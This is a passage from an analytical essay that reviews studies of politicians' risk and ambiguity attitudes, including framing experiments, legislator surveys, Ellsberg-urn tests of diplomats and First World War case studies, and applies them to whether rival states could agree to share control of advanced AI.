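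These legislators were therefore as easily swayed by the description as other people. An adviser who described an AI treaty as a loss of primacy might persuade a majority to reject it, even if the same majority would have accepted it when described as a gain. Choosing the gamble doesn't show how strongly the legislators liked risk, because both programmes save 200 people on average and even a very slight preference for risk is enough. In the earlier formula, any r above 1 would lead to that choice, whereas two evenly matched states with costs of 0.1 need an r of at least 1.32 to rule out every division.

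The disease problem doesn't always produce this result either. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, failed to reproduce the result during the COVID pandemic, when the story was much more realistic. Other researchers succeeded at about the same time, so it is unclear when the effect occurs.

Studies disagree about whether politicians are more or less prone to such effects than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) found that elected politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less drawn to gambles over losses, though their choices still violated expected utility theory. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other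 people did. *In a league of their own* reports that Dutch local politicians and students mostly judge and decide alike.

Linde and Vis also tested what politicians treat as a loss when a decision affects both their votes and their policies. Votes seemed to matter more. A leader might therefore see an unpopular AI settlement as a loss, even if it gave the country more than expected. This would combine the fear of losing office with the dislike of losses, which are separate explanations in theory.

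An experiment on 440 local politicians in the United States, reported in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019), gives some direct support to the first of these. The researchers reminded some of the politicians that their decision would be public and could affect their chances at the next election. The reminder made them more likely to gamble, but only if they wanted to be re-elected. In the study of three parliaments, by contrast, emphasising accountability made no clear difference. The gamble was chosen by 54 per cent of legislators when accountability was emphasised and 60 per cent when it was not.

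Sheffer and colleagues also asked whether legislators would put more money into a disappointing project, as a government might do if it had spent heavily on an AI race and fallen behind. In the scenario, a $500 million loan programme had returned less than promised, and officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. Of 382 legislators, 84 per cent agreed, compared with 71 per cent of citizens.

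This is weaker evidence that past losses drove the decision than it seems. If they had, support should have been higher when the programme was $200 million short than when it was $50 million short, but it was slightly lower, at 81 per cent rather than 86. The legislators may instead have trusted the officials' forecast more than citizens did.

### Whether politicians are bolder than voters

Politics is an insecure career, so it may attract people who don't mind risk. *Are political representatives more risk-loving than the electorate?* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 175 members of the German federal parliament and 123 members of four state parliaments. On a scale from 0 to 10, the politicians rated their willingness to take risks at 6.4 on average, while the general public averaged 4.8. The difference remained when the researchers compared each politician with a citizen of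 the same sex and education and a similar age, and when they included only citizens with a strong interest in politics.

Only about a quarter of the legislators replied, and Heß and colleagues could not rule out that some had their staff fill in the questionnaire. A bigger problem for the theory of war is that a politician can be more willing to take risks than the average voter and still be risk-averse.

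The survey's other test has the same limitation. It asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and to decide how much of it to invest, with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing half of it. The politicians invested more on average. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything, and so would someone with an r of 0.5 who considered only this money. Anyone who held some back was therefore more risk-averse than the cautious state in the earlier examples, while someone who invested everything could be either risk-seeking or moderately cautious.

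Heß and colleagues point out that politicians rarely make far-reaching decisions alone, and that democratic institutions limit the influence of any one person's attitude. Those limits might matter less for a secret operation against a rival's AI programme, because a president could approve it with only a few advisers involved.

### Diplomats and unknown odds

The best evidence on officials' attitudes to ambiguity comes from the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries, including 43 negotiators. Most of the others represented campaign groups or were academics. Each participant chose between Ellsberg's two urns, one with known odds and one without, and could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it. One in every 50 participants played for real money.

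| | Preferred known odds | Indifferent | Preferred unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants (80) | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Italian university students (189) | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9% |

If two rival leaders resembled two people picked at random from this conference, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that both preferred unknown odds and about a 28 per cent chance that at least one did. But a hopeful state can often still reach a deal with a cautious one. The experiment also doesn't show how strong the preference was, and a mild preference may not rule out every division.

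Berger and Bosetti also offered an urn that one expert believed held only red balls and another believed held only black balls. Governments will face similar disagreements about AI. About half of the conference participants preferred an urn with known contents, and a fifth preferred the disputed one. Many of those who disliked unknown odds correctly treated a two-stage lottery with known odds as an even chance, so their caution did not seem to come from an inability to calculate.

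Officials might behave differently in their own field. Berger and Bosetti mention the competence hypothesis, which holds that people are more willing to bet on uncertain events when they feel knowledgeable about them. A general who avoids betting on an unfamiliar urn might still bet on a military campaign. The urn bets also offered only gains, so the results don't show how the same people would respond to an ambiguous threat of defeat.

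People who are cautious about ambiguity in urn experiments may not be as cautious in decisions that involve other people. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues ran a game with 1,500 people in Spain in which a group succeeded only if its members together contributed enough (*The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*). Under the maxmin rule, people should have contributed more when they did not know the odds of success or the amount required, but on average this ambiguity did not change how much they contributed.

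Even leaders who dislike ambiguity might not settle, because they could be less sure of a rival's compliance with a settlement than of the outcome of a fight. We can't tell from urn experiments which of these a government would find harder to predict.

### Caution in the record of past conflicts

Bas and Schub looked for caution in how states behave. They developed a measure of how uncertain a war's outcome would be, taking into account every country that might join in. Uncertainty is highest when there are many powerful states of similar strength, because any of them could change the result. They compared this measure with data on militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as wars.

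According to the summary in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent when uncertainty rises from a low level (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th). In a separate model, the same rise reduces the expected number of new conflicts each year from around 11 to less than 1. The first fall is just over a third and the second more than nine tenths, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Within regions, the effect on the probability of conflict was not always statistically significant.

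If greater uncertainty means odds closer to even, these findings fit risk-averse states better than risk-seeking ones. With costs of 0.1, two risk-averse states (r = 0.5) have a bargaining range 0.68 wide at even odds, but only 0.36 wide when one has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Two risk-seeking states (r = 2) have no range at even odds and a range of about 0.11 when one has a 90 per cent chance. Risk-neutral states have a range of 0.20 in both cases. Widespread risk-seeking should therefore have made conflict more common when wars were hard to predict.

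Other explanations are possible. Whatever its attitude to risk, a state may hold back because it fears that a third country will join the war against it. Chicago Policy Review calls the pattern ambiguity-averse, but the measure captures how evenly power is spread, not whether governments knew the odds. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because Bas and Schub found the most caution in systems with many powers, and a contest between two leading countries is the opposite unless other powers could decide its outcome.

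Some kinds of government may also be more cautious than others. *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk* (Weitsman and Shambaugh, 2002) studied countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992 and found that democracies were more risk-averse whatever their strategic situation. It also found that countries changing from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than countries whose system of government was stable.

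However, they relied on Bueno de Mesquita's indicator, which O'Neill criticised because a state can score as cautious through luck. Democracies could score as cautious simply because they have had reliable allies. The finding is a poor basis for predicting that the United States would be more willing than China to share control of AI. It doesn't contradict the German survey, which compared politicians with their own voters rather than one kind of government with another.

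### Gamblers or optimists in the First World War

In *Gambling on War* (2018), the economic historian Roger Ransom argues that leaders in the First World War repeatedly took risks to avoid losses, as prospect theory would predict. His examples include the mobilisations of 1914, Germany's plan for a rapid victory over France, the decisions to fight on after that plan failed, the high-casualty offensives from Gallipoli to the Somme, and the German submarine campaign of 1917. Myerson reviews the argument in *Game Theory and the First World War* (2021).

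Myerson agrees that risk-seeking seems easy to identify in these decisions, but says it is hard to explain. In wartime, political leaders had to leave strategy to generals, and armies were less likely to promote a general who lacked a strong will to win. Politicians who expected to lose their positions without a decisive victory had their own reason to gamble.

Personal ambition may also have mattered before the First World War. Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the German army in 1914, was the nephew of the general who had defeated France in 1870. Myerson suggests that Moltke had little left to achieve except a victory to match his uncle's, which would have made a bold plan attractive even if it risked a much wider war. A leader who wanted to be remembered for winning the AI race might have a similar motive.

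Overconfidence could have produced the same decisions. Myerson describes the theory of groupthink, in which members of a group in conflict come to believe in their own strength and virtue, see the enemy as weak, stupid or too evil to negotiate with, and treat doubters as disloyal. Such beliefs may have helped groups survive, because they make people more willing to fight and may intimidate rivals. They also undermine the assumption of common beliefs, since members of each society can agree with one another but disagree with the enemy.

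Even a cautious government that judged its chances accurately might have chosen war. German leaders feared that Russia's modernised army would be stronger than theirs by 1917, and a commitment problem of that kind can lead even a risk-neutral state to attack. The fact that Germany took an enormous chance therefore doesn't show that its leaders had a taste for risk. Ransom's examples also come from a war that happened, and a fair comparison would need to include crises in which leaders declined to gamble.

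Finding out what odds leaders thought they faced is the best way to separate optimism from a taste for risk. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often treat their information about an enemy as more precise than it is. He expects this to happen most when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials who handle diplomacy don't help make the estimates. He tested the argument by measuring certainty in declassified documents about Cold War crises that involved the United States.

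States that are too sure of their estimates could also lose the caution that comes from ambiguity. If two maxmin states wrongly narrowed their range of estimates, each would demand more to stay at peace, as it would after receiving better intelligence, even though its taste for risk had not increased.

### Why public statements reveal little

A government's public position on limiting AI is poor evidence of its attitude to risk. A government that calls for shared safety limits on the most advanced systems may only want to make the race less dangerous, which both risk-seeking and cautious governments would favor. It might also support limits because it is behind and hopes to slow the leader down, or because voters like the idea.

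A refusal to negotiate is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the government thinks its chances are good, doubts that inspectors would catch cheating, or wants a better offer. President Trump's slogan about winning AI does not show a taste for risk either. A very cautious leader could believe it and therefore be eager to share control before anyone won.

To reveal a taste for risk, a government would have to reject a guaranteed share that it trusted in favor of a gamble worth less on average. Governments rarely face such a choice in public. A government that likes gambling has good reason to hide it if it wants allies, and one that seems willing to gamble may be bluffing.

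### What a convincing measurement would require

Researchers could ask current or former officials to choose between half of the control over advanced AI for certain and various chances of full control, a choice that decides whether a bargaining range exists. They would first have to define half of the control, perhaps as an equal vote on how to use every system, since O'Neill's objection applies to any vaguer measure. An official who chose the gamble even when the chance was below 40 per cent would be risk-seeking enough to reject an equal division in the example with even odds and costs of 0.1.

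The same method would work for ambiguity. Instead of a known chance, researchers could offer a chance somewhere between a low estimate, L, and a high one, H, and find the known chance, k, that the official considered equally good. The weight on the worst case would then be

a = (H − k) / (H − L).

An official who considered a chance of between 30 and 70 per cent just as good as a known 40 per cent chance would have an a of 0.75. Researchers would need to measure a separately for the chance that a treaty would hold, because someone could be hopeful about war and fearful about treaties, or the reverse.

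The official would also have to see the choice described both as a gain and as a loss. Someone who changed their answer after comparing the two descriptions would not have a stable taste for risk. Presenting the gamble as an attack, a race or a peaceful lottery would show whether the official liked risk or fighting. Researchers could have some participants decide alone and others with advisers, and could tell some that a bad result would remove them from office.

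Hypothetical answers might still differ from decisions in a crisis. Historians could check this by following Schub's example and recording the odds officials wrote down before they chose, including in crises that ended peacefully. If officials repeatedly chose to fight when, by their own estimates, fighting was worse on average than a deal they trusted, that would be good evidence of a taste for risk. The relevant records about AI are likely to stay secret for decades.

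Even then, averages would be of limited use, because very few people would decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme. If only one official in twenty liked risk that much, most pairs of leaders could find a division they both preferred to fighting, but a particular pair might not, and surveying other officials would do little to predict this.
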